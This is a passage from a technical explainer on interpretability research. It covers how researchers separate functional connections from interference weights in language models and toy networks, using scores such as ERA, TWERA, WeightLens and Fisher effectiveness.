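The opposite error is an edge that scores 1 and does nothing useful. In the earlier example, a feature receives 0.92 through an accidental overlap and 0.6 through a functional connection. As long as both sources remain in the graph, the accidental edge outranks the functional one at every threshold, so it can score 1 while the functional edge scores 1/3. The 25 votes are far from independent evidence because every setting uses the same attributions. If interference edges have the larger attributions, every setting ranks them higher.

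If an edge has a high score, other researchers using other thresholds from the same range would have drawn it too. An explanation built on a low-scoring edge depends on a threshold somebody chose by hand. The score is therefore worth checking before building an explanation on an edge, but it does not measure whether the model would predict worse without that edge.

Varying the data provides evidence that varying the threshold can't. *Certified Circuits* runs a discovery method on random subsets of a dataset and keeps the components whose role is stable. It formally guarantees that the circuit won't change if someone edits up to a certain number of examples. This would remove edges that depend on the peculiarities of a few prompts. But interference edges can also survive, because the virtual weight between two features is the same on every prompt. If the two are often active together, their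 accidental edge will keep appearing across subsets as reliably as a functional one.

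## Reading connections from weights that do not depend on the input

A virtual weight is the same on every prompt, so a researcher can also read the weights without running any prompts. For any feature, the weights show every earlier feature that could directly raise or lower it, including those that no test prompt activated. But they also include connections between features that never fire together, which attribution graphs leave out.

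### The fixed part of a connection

Dunefsky and colleagues call the virtual weight the "input-invariant" part of a connection and the source's activation the "input-dependent" part. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt can establish that the surname feature mattered there, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname appears. A researcher can start on the first question by comparing the virtual weights from the Polish and English surname features to the later feature. The second question also requires activations, because the answer depends on what else is in the text.

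The same arithmetic works for single tokens. The dot product of a token's embedding, the fixed vector the model starts from, with a feature's encoder vector gives the token's direct effect on the feature. The list of these numbers for the whole vocabulary is the feature's "de-embedding". For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From this list, Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones, without running the model on any text.

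For connections through attention, the fixed part includes the head's matrix, and the input-dependent part includes how strongly the head attends to the source's token.

### Years in GPT-2

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this "greater-than" circuit in 2023 and found that the MLP in layer 10 is important. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most between starting years. They then looked at what feeds these features through one attention head in layer 9, which had stood out when they traced a single prompt.

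On the prompts, the strongest contributions through this head came from layer-0 features whose top tokens were two-digit numbers. This is expected, since every prompt contains one. But the layer-0 features with the largest fixed weights also had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, even though only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers. In this case, the largest weights corresponded to connections that the model uses.

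The features also suggest how GPT-2 makes the comparison. Each of the three most variable features responds to starting years in a certain range, and it raises the scores of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. Several such features together approximate "greater than".

To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable transcoder features in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the starting year and earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features scored higher than the same number of MLP neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score, perhaps because that feature raises all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model.

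This test removed whole features, so it's better evidence for the features than for any weight between them. The researchers also used activations to decide where to look. They chose the features from the 100 prompts and the attention head from a single prompt, so they were using the fixed weights to fill in a circuit they had already located.

In a harder test, they tried to work out what each of nine randomly chosen layer-8 features responds to, using weights and activations but not the text. In most cases they also hid which layer-0 features were active. Five guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One of the mostly right guesses shows how fixed weights can mislead. The weights led back to layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the researchers guessed that the feature fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but its strongest examples were all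 forms of "caught".

### Large weights that no text uses

GPT-2's transcoders have about 25,000 features per layer. With more features, the raw list becomes much harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes their 18-layer model say the name of a game. They ranked its connections by the size of their virtual weights. Another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee were near the top, but many of the other strong connections had no clear relation to games.

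To find out how common this is, they surveyed 1,000 features, spread evenly over the layers, that fire on addition prompts and appear in pruned attribution graphs. They checked every input and output connection of each feature, and called a connection unused if its two ends never fired together in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data.

The smallest weights were very often unused, but a significant proportion of the largest positive weights were unused too, even among the top one in a million. In a dictionary of 10 million features, that top group contains about ten connections per feature, roughly as many as a researcher would list as a feature's main connections.

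If a positive weight joins two features that never fire together in the sample, it has never contributed to the target's activation there, so it can't have helped the model's predictions on this data. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such a weight, whereas crowding among feature directions would produce many by accident. This is a good reason to suspect interference, but Ameisen and colleagues don't treat it as conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens where the connection matters.

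This problem is more serious for rarer features. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, an average feature fires about once in 114,000 tokens, or about 1,300 times in the sample. If its target never fires alongside it, the connection can't matter often. But a feature that fires once in 50 million tokens would appear only about three times, too few to draw that conclusion.

The survey also measured whether weights were used, not why some went unused. These weights belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model's MLPs, and some of them may come from the transcoder's imperfect training rather than a shortage of dimensions in the model. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledge that the earlier work suggested interference here "without further evidence".

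### Multiplying by coactivation

If disuse is the problem, the obvious correction is to multiply each weight by a measure of how much the data uses it. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. Let *V* be the virtual weight, *s* the source's activation and *t* the target's, and let E[ ] be an average over all tokens in a dataset. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

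ERA = *V* × E[*s* · 1(*t* > 0)],

where 1(*t* > 0) is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. This is the direct part of the attribution edge, averaged over the dataset, with a zero for every token where the target is off. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

TWERA = *V* × E[*s* · *t*] / E[*t*].

It gives the average edge when each token counts in proportion to the target's activation.

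In an example dataset of 1,000 tokens, one connection has a weight of 0.8, but its two features never fire together. A second connection has a weight of only 0.05. Its target is active on only ten tokens, with a value of 2, and its source has a value of 5 on all ten. E[*s* · *t*] is therefore 10 × 5 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.1, and E[*t*] is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02. Their ratio is 5, and multiplying it by the weight gives 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. A third connection has a weight of −0.8 and turns its target off whenever its source fires.

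| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active together | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Source silences target | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

ERA is lower for the second connection because it averages over all 1,000 tokens. If the same pattern occurred on 100 tokens instead of ten, ERA would rise tenfold and TWERA would stay at 0.25. ERA therefore favours common targets over rare ones, while TWERA does not.

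Weighting by the target's activation also reduces the effect of weak activations, which often have little to do with a feature's main meaning. Suppose the target in the second connection is also active at 0.1 on fifty other tokens, and an unrelated source, also with a weight of 0.05, is active at 5 on those tokens. Under ERA, the unrelated source scores 0.0125, five times as much as the related one. Under TWERA, the unrelated source scores 0.05 and the related one scores 0.20.

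When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The other game feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed, while many unrelated features dropped out. The raw weights therefore contained a useful signal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers also saw that features for harmful requests receive input from features for specific kinds of harm, but they found most global connections "rather difficult to understand".

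TWERA removes large unused weights, but one reason for caution is that it also gives high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights, because their features are often strongly active together. In the example of 4,096 random vectors in 256 dimensions, a typical accidental overlap is about 0.06. If the source is active at 5 whenever the target fires, this overlap gets a TWERA of 0.3, higher than the second connection in the table, even though there is no functional connection. A source that is always on would pass this test with every target whose overlap is positive. Olah and colleagues compared such scores with a known answer in a toy model, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats the comparison with more methods.

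ERA and TWERA also cover only the direct route through the residual stream. The connection from the starting year to the layer-10 features in GPT-2 runs through an attention head, so neither score would include it. Ameisen and colleagues consider computing a separate weight for every head, but these weights would leave out routes that pass through several heads and would be useful only to a researcher who understood where each head attends.

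The scores also depend on the dataset. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) objects to TWERA for this reason and proposes WeightLens, which needs no dataset. WeightLens keeps a connection between features only if its weight is at least three standard deviations from the average for that pair of layers. It collects the tokens that should activate a feature, either directly or through the feature's strongest earlier connections, then runs the model on these tokens and keeps those that do activate it.

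The second step is necessary because accidental overlaps can be outliers too. For any one direction, about ten of the 4,096 random vectors would have overlaps that pass a cut-off of three standard deviations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained confirmed descriptions for 59% of the features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the rest respond to context rather than to particular tokens, and these weights can't capture that. The check also tests tokens rather than individual connections, so a token may activate the feature by a different route from the one inferred from the weights.

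### Silenced features look unused

The first and third connections in the table both score 0, although one has no effect and the other inhibits its target every time. Both formulas count only tokens where the target is active, so they exclude every token where inhibition succeeds.

The score can even shrink to zero as inhibition gets stronger. Suppose a target fires when its input exceeds 2, and it receives an input of 5 from other sources on each of twenty tokens. An inhibiting source has an activation of 5 on ten of these tokens. With a weight of −0.4, it lowers the input on those ten to 3, so the target still fires and the connection has a TWERA of −0.75. With a weight of −0.8, it lowers the input to 1, so the target stays off and the TWERA is 0. A filter based on this score would delete the stronger connection and keep the weaker one.

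For this reason, the survey's evidence is much weaker for negative weights. Large negative weights were often unused, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would be unsurprising even without interference. In a toy model by Olah and colleagues, some weights between two sets of features were very large and negative, even though the two sets never occurred together in the data and so didn't need to inhibit each other. A large negative weight between features that never coactivate could therefore be functional inhibition or a harmless accidental overlap.

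One can tell them apart by asking what the target would do without the connection. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson subtract the connection's contribution from the target's input, apply the activation function again and record the change. In the example with a weight of −0.8, removing the connection would raise the target's input from 1 to 5, so the target would fire at 5. The connection's effect is therefore −5 on each of the ten tokens, where ERA and TWERA record nothing. If the target would have stayed off without the connection, the effect is zero.

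One feature in their small model, for example, fires on newlines in code. Its most helpful inputs include negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which make it harder for those tokens to activate the feature. WeightLens would also miss inputs like these, because it keeps only tokens that activate a feature.

The calculation takes a lot of compute for a large dictionary. ERA and TWERA need only pairs of features that are both active, which means fewer than 4,000 pairs per token when 88 features are active. To find silenced targets, a researcher has to check every active source against all the later features it might have kept off. With 10 million features, that could mean hundreds of millions of pairs per token.

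### Fewer features instead of a better score

Ameisen and colleagues also tried studying fewer features. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer model, they published a map of the virtual weights among 2,931 of these features. They could plot each feature's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums, so they knew exactly which sums activated it and didn't have to guess from examples of text.

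With this restriction, most connections made sense without any coactivation score. Features for one of the numbers feed lookup features, which respond to a combination such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. The lookup features then feed features for properties of the sum. The path for 36 + 59 was one case of this pattern, and the weights contain the others. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Some lookup features also directly raise the scores of matching answers, and features for the rough size of the sum raise the scores of all answers in their range.

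An independent reason to expect the lookup step is that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. Something has to combine the two numbers first, and the weights show features that do this.

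Restricting the features to one task also keeps some inhibitory connections that ERA and TWERA would lose, because a target has to fire on ten of the sums but doesn't have to fire on the same ones as the source that inhibits it. The restriction still removes any feature that is silent on every addition prompt, even if keeping it silent is important for getting the answer right.

The evidence that this removed interference is that the remaining connections seem to make sense. Ameisen and colleagues didn't remove individual weights from the map and measure the loss. Some interference could also seem to make sense. A functional connection between two features also produces weights between other pairs of features whose directions overlap with theirs. If similar features have similar directions, these interference weights will connect features with related meanings.

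Addition is also unusually easy to check, because a researcher can list every possible input. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many addition features when they relied on text examples alone. For example, they labelled a lookup feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every input for a subject such as refusals, so a functional connection there may look like interference only because one of its features has the wrong label.

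## A toy model in which the true connections are known

Nobody knows which of a language model's connections are functional, so we can't check a pruning score against the correct answer. In July 2025, Olah and colleagues created a case where the answer is known by training small networks on tasks whose correct connections they had chosen in advance. They describe the results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like "a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting.

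### An identity circuit in 20 dimensions

The first network is a larger version of the one that fitted three features into a plane. It has 100 input features, each active 2% of the time, so about two are active at once. With a matrix *W* that compresses them into 20 dimensions and a bias *b*, it computes

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x* + *b*).

Elhage and colleagues introduced this network to study how features share space, but Olah and colleagues interpret it as a very simple circuit. The network is again trained to return its input unchanged, so the correct table of connections is the identity matrix. The trained network's table is instead *W*ᵀ*W*.

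If the feature directions all have length 1, the lower bound on overlaps means that the typical accidental weight is at least 0.2. The table then contains 100 true weights of 1 and 9,900 accidental weights of around 0.2, and a cut-off on size separates the two groups fairly well.

Weights in language models are harder to separate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted features from a one-layer language model and plotted a histogram of each feature's weights to all output tokens. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the histogram resembles the toy network's. But for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, the weights to plausible and implausible tokens overlap in size.

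### True and accidental weights of the same size

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the function

*y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*),

where *A* is a table of 128 × 128 true weights and every entry of *v* is −0.1. The features form eight blocks of 16, with no true connections between blocks. Within a block, each weight has a 10% chance of being non-zero, in which case it has a random value between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 true connections among 16,384 pairs. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active together.

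The trained network has to fit all this through 16 dimensions. One matrix compresses the inputs and another reads out the outputs, and their product is the table of virtual weights. The two matrices contain 4,096 trainable numbers in total, a quarter of the number of virtual weights, so training can't adjust one virtual weight without changing others. Because the true weights range down to zero, any cut-off on size either removes weak true connections or keeps accidental ones.

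The researchers had to search for settings that gave this result. They also wanted two training runs to differ, but not so much that each included the weights the other left out. They found such settings, but not when they trained the network to convergence. *Matryoshka attribution* repeated the experiment and matched the original pattern consistently only after freezing the compressing matrix. The toy networks therefore show that interference can produce the patterns in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The resemblance is weak evidence that interference did produce them, because the researchers chose the settings to get that resemblance.

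### Two definitions of interference

Under one definition, the interference in each virtual weight is the trained weight minus the ideal weight. In the toy network, the ideal weights are the entries of *A*. To find the ideal weights in a language model, researchers would have to give every pair of features an independent weight and train all these weights to lower the loss.

The other definition uses Δ*L*, the loss without a weight minus the loss with it. A weight helps if Δ*L* is positive and is interference if Δ*L* is zero or negative.

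The definitions can disagree even when a target's only input comes from a single source. Suppose that source is active at strength 1 and the loss is the squared error.

| True weight | Trained weight | Trained minus true | Loss with the weight | Loss without it | Δ*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.64 | +0.55 |
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.21 |

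Under both definitions, the weight that should be 0 is pure interference. The definitions differ on the weight that should be 0.2 but came out at 0.7. Under the first, it is a true connection with 0.5 of interference added. Under the second, the whole weight is interference, because the network does better without it.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose source A should have a weight of 1 but training gave it only 0.6, and source B should have a weight of 0 but has 0.3. When both are active at strength 1, the target gets 0.9 instead of the correct 1. Deleting B's weight lowers this to 0.6 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.16. If the two are usually active together, B's weight is useful by the second definition, although all of it is interference by the first. B's weight is useful only because A's is too small, so Δ*L* depends on the other weights in the network.

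The second definition suits pruning better, because pruning either keeps a weight whole or deletes it. Turner, Wu and Batson adopted that definition in their later work for the Transformer Circuits Thread.

Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much compute, so Olah and colleagues suggest applying them to a small sample of weights and using the results to check scores that take less compute. Even with unlimited compute, the first definition would have complications, because training the separate weights might add connections that the compressed network never represented, or create new superposition if several layers changed at once.

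A shortcut would be to calculate the ideal weights from the trained ones. In Anthropic's May 2023 note, Olah had assumed that the compressed matrix is a sum with one contribution from each ideal weight. Methods from compressed sensing, which recover a sparse list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements, might then recover the ideal weights. But Olah and colleagues came to doubt this assumption. Suppose a network has to double each of two features and stores both on one dimension, with positive values for one and negative for the other. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but the sum would predict 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the weight needed. In such cases, the compressed weight may be closer to the largest contribution than to the total.

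### Testing the cheap scores

Knowing the true connections, Olah and colleagues tested four easily computed scores against them: the size of the virtual weight, its expected attribution (ERA), its target-weighted attribution (TWERA), and how often its two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if its Δ*L* was above 0.0001.

The usual way to test such a ranking is to plot precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights selected. But recall counts every real weight equally. Suppose one real weight has a Δ*L* of 0.05 and the other nine have 0.0002 each. A score that finds only the nine small weights has a recall of 90%, while a score that finds only the large one has a recall of 10%, even though the large weight provides 97% of the total benefit.

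Olah and colleagues therefore replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of Δ*L* over the selected weights. The scores that take little compute looked much more promising on this measure. But wrongly keeping a harmless weight still lowers precision as much as keeping a very harmful one.

The toy network also leaves out the problem that ERA and TWERA were meant to solve. Its inputs are active independently of one another, so it has no pairs like Polish surnames and Java line breaks, which never occur together. ERA multiplies all the weights into a given target by roughly the same number, so it ranks them almost as their size would. A good result here is therefore only weak evidence of how well these scores remove unused weights in a language model.

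*Matryoshka attribution* raises a different objection, that loss gain adds up the effects of separate ablations, while pruning removes many weights at once. In the example with sources A and B, deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.99, but the separate values of Δ*L* add up to only 0.63. The paper therefore keeps the highest-ranked weights, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss of the remaining network.

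The paper also adds two methods that use the loss directly. Expected Gradients averages how sensitive the loss is to each weight at random points between the weight's ablated and full values. The paper's own method learns a score for each weight by repeatedly running the network, keeping only a random number of the top-scoring weights each time. Both methods identified the true connections, and the weights with a high Δ*L*, far better than the four scores that take little compute. Pruning by the learned scores brought the loss below that of the unpruned network, as one would expect if the deleted weights were harmful. But both methods need a separate number for every pair of features, which is impractical for a large CLT.

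### Training the network twice

Another test doesn't require knowing the true connections. Olah and colleagues retrained the first network with a different random seed, which changes both the starting weights and the sample of data, and plotted each weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The true weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the true weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree. Batson had earlier noticed a similar pattern when comparing the weights of two language models.

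This happens because the task determines the true weights but not the arrangement of the features. Many arrangements of 100 directions in 20 dimensions work about equally well, and each has its own accidental overlaps. A researcher could therefore keep only the connections that reappear in a second model. The two models would provide separate evidence, unlike the votes in CIRCUS. This method requires training a second model and matching its features to those of the first.

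The test fails if the data favour one arrangement of features, because the accidental overlaps then reappear across seeds too. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the correlations between features in a small synthetic task. The arrangements differed widely between seeds when the features were independent, but were nearly identical when all the features were strongly correlated. They also trained image classifiers on four datasets, with five seeds for each setting, and compared the overlaps between the directions for different classes. These overlaps had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds.

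Some of those overlaps, such as the one between the directions for "cat" and "dog", may be useful. The experiment didn't measure whether removing an overlap would raise the loss. But features in language are correlated as well, so a connection that appears in two language models could still be interference. A connection that appears in only one of them could still be functional, because two models could learn different circuits that do the same job equally well. The toy task rules this out because it has only one correct table.

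### Whether interference matters for safety

Whether a researcher can ignore interference weights depends on the research question. Olah and colleagues care most about alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended. They tentatively suggest that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, because these weights are essentially noise. On this view, anything a model has learned to do, including anything dangerous, should depend on its functional connections.

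They also say that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they aren't fully convinced of it. They find a weaker version more likely, in which interference matters much less than functional connections do. They think the answer could determine whether researchers can analyse a whole model through its weights at all.

One reason for doubt is that Δ*L* is an average. Suppose a model has learned an unusual response to a phrase that appears in one example in a million. If removing the connection behind this response raises the loss by 5 on that example, the connection's Δ*L* is 0.000005. A cut-off of 0.0001 would classify the connection as interference, even though a safety researcher would want to find it.

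Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that interference may also help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In the 100-feature network, suppose a target overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2 with each of the 99 other features. An attacker changes each of these features by 0.02, choosing the signs so that all the effects push the target in the same direction. The target's input moves by 99 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.4. The whole change, measured as a vector, has a length of 0.2, and a change of that length to the target's own feature would move its input by only 0.2. On ordinary data, where about two features are active at a time, the overlaps almost never add up like this.

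Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in networks of the same size. They varied superposition by changing how often features were active, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared, average interference was about twice as high after normal training as after this training. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether training on adversarial examples reduces superposition, which they had to estimate indirectly. The estimate fell, but this doesn't establish that superposition makes a full-sized network vulnerable.

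Stevinson and colleagues found that all 1,000 attempts at an attack failed when their synthetic network had as many dimensions as classes. In image classifiers for ten classes, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The prediction's correlation with the actual effect was 0.89 with two dimensions before the output, but 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

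If the hypothesis is even partly right, deleting interference edges from a graph would remove the explanation for some of a model's failures. Researchers wouldn't detect this by measuring Δ*L* on ordinary text, because an attacker chooses inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain.

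## A one-layer language model whose connections were scored by their effects

Language models don't come with a list of correct connections, but in a small enough model researchers can estimate the effect of every weight, then remove a few thousand weights one at a time and measure the loss. Turner, Wu and Batson, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, did this with a transformer of 2.9 million parameters.

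Their model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and takes up to 1,024 tokens as input. The researchers trained it on English text and computer code. The text included some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN".

None of the model's three paths to the output ranks this "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position adds most to " Mrs", the path through attention adds most to "ely", and the path through the MLP adds most to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three. Each path therefore makes many large contributions to tokens that make no sense here, and the numbers alone don't show which of these contributions help the model in other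 contexts.

### Six families of weights

To study individual connections, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get a weight for each pair of endpoints. The model has no normalisation layers, so these weights are fixed and there is no denominator to freeze.

An input to the expanded model has two parts, one of 4,096 tokens and one of 1,024 positions in the text. The tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible sources, all labeled "tokens" in the names below.

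| Family | What the weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to an output | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to an output | 83.9 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to an output | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a feature | 83.9 million |
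| QK | Two tokens or positions, to set how strongly one attends to the other | 104.9 million |

Each attention head has a fixed OV matrix, which it applies to the information it moves between token positions, and a fixed QK matrix, which determines where it attends. The families with OV or QK in their names are large because each of the four heads has its own set. Attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues have no counterpart to the QK family because they freeze the attention pattern.

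The total is 331,350,016 weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original because it includes a correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. That correction has no virtual weight, so the scores don't cover it.

As in the toy network, the expansion adds no free parameters. For example, the 16.8 million weights directly from vocabulary tokens to outputs all come from two matrices that together contain 2.1 million numbers. Turner, Wu and Batson think this is why the weight from "IN" to "utions" is so large, since training would have had no reason to make it large if each weight could be set separately.

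### Effect on the output and effect on the loss

The first of their two scores, effectiveness, measures how far a weight moves the model's output probabilities. Let *a* be the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits on one token of text, and let *p* be the model's output probabilities there. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var*ₚ*(*a*)],

where Var*ₚ* is the variance of the changes, with each possible next token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the text. Variance is a suitable measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, and the variance is then zero. The formula estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. It uses a quantity called the Fisher information, so the researchers also call the score Fisher effectiveness. Its unit is the nat, the unit of the model's loss.

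The second score, helpfulness, is the Δ*L* of the toy network, the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight.

Both scores are easy to work out for a weight that changes only one logit. If the weight adds *a* to the logit of a token with probability *p*, its effectiveness on that occasion is ½*p*(1 − *p*)*a*². Removing it changes the loss by

log(1 − *p*(1 − e⁻ᵃ)),

plus *a* if the token is the one that actually comes next. Here are the results for a contribution of 2:

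| Probability of the token | Effectiveness | Loss change on removal, token wrong | Loss change on removal, token right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0009 | +2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.19 | +1.81 |

The contribution is the same size in both rows, but its effectiveness is 160 times higher in the second. A large contribution towards an implausible token barely changes the output, because other paths have already made that token very unlikely.

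Effectiveness has no sign, so a helpful weight and a harmful one can have the same score. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.2 in many similar contexts, and the token does come next in 20% of them. Removing the weight then raises the average loss by 0.2 × 1.81 − 0.8 × 0.19, or 0.21. If the token comes next in only 5% of the contexts, removing the weight lowers the average loss by 0.09. The weight's effectiveness is 0.32 in both cases. The weight reduces the average loss whenever the token comes next in more than about 9.5% of the contexts, so it can raise a token's probability well above its true frequency and still be helpful overall.

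The exact KL divergence is also 0.21, while the effectiveness formula estimates it as 0.32. The estimate is much closer for smaller contributions. For a contribution of 0.2 at the same probability, the estimate is 0.0032 and the exact value is 0.0031.

The two scores are linked. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, removing a weight could never lower the average loss, because no other probabilities would give a lower one. So a weight can be harmful only where the model's predictions are wrong, as when the model gives "utions" some probability after "IN" and should give it none.

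To score a weight that leads to a feature, the researchers first calculate how much the feature's activation would change without the weight, and then calculate how that change would affect the logits. The first step gives a weight credit for successfully inhibiting the feature.

Scoring a QK weight takes another step, because a change in attention may not change the output. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, and one QK weight adds 1 to the first token's attention score. Without the weight, the first token's share of attention falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the second's rises to 0.73. If the two tokens carry the same information, this shift doesn't affect the output, and the weight's effectiveness is zero. The formula for QK weights is approximate, partly because it assumes that a shift in attention never switches a feature on or off.

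Turner, Wu and Batson computed effectiveness for every weight in the model, using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes much more compute to measure. The short formula above covers the three families that lead to logits, but the other three have no formula that simple. The sign of the score is also hard to determine, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and these effects nearly cancel. They therefore measured helpfulness only for the weights in their worked examples, a random sample of 7,765 weights, and another 1,111 chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness ranks.

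### From "IN" to "utions", and three features

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the token's largest direct weight to any output, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights. It is also harmful, because "utions" is always the wrong continuation.

When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "T" and "E" took first and second place. The others near the top were also capital-letter endings that sound plausible after "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gave much the same top few. Size does little to separate these weights, since the median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the largest.

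This example is stronger evidence than the unused connections that Ameisen and colleagues found in a large CLT, which may have come partly from the CLT's errors. The connection here runs from a token to an output, so no transcoder is involved and nobody had to guess what a feature means. But the cause is somewhat uncertain, because the model trained on only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights, though the model would still have had only 256 dimensions to work with.

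A feature for Chinese text shows that raw weights can also work well. Its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes the model uses to start Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lead to pieces of European words, such as " fran". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

Sorting by effectiveness only partly helped with a third case. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Those weights are ineffective or harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down. Most of the weights that then rank high are helpful, but they also include the feature's most harmful weights. A weight has to affect the output to do harm, so any score that favors large effects will rank the most harmful weights high along with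 the most helpful ones.

In these three cases, the weights connect directly to the output. The last case concerns the inputs that activate a feature. This feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in the blocks of repeated declarations common in Java and C# code. Its largest positive inputs are positions in the text, so a researcher who listed them might conclude that the feature tracks position. The newline token is far down the list, among the weak positive inputs.

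The position weights have little net effect on the feature, because position reaches it by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Across 271 stretches of text, as one contribution increased, the other decreased by almost exactly the same amount. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input the feature needs to fire.

Sorting by effectiveness brought up the newline token and a set of negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. On any whitespace in code, the attention heads pick up similar evidence from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");". Suppose this evidence supplies an input of 6 and the feature fires above 5. A newline adds 0.2, so the feature fires at 6.2. A space subtracts 3, leaving 3, so the feature stays off. In ordinary prose, attention might supply only 1, and the feature stays off for both tokens. So attention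 detects the code, and the direct weights prevent the feature from firing on the wrong kind of whitespace. Inhibition, which ERA and TWERA would miss, matters more here than excitation.

### How much of the model can go

To see whether the pattern holds across the model, Turner, Wu and Batson plotted effectiveness against helpfulness for their sample of 1,111 weights. The least effective weights necessarily had helpfulness close to zero. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families, the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. There was no such consistent gap in raw size.

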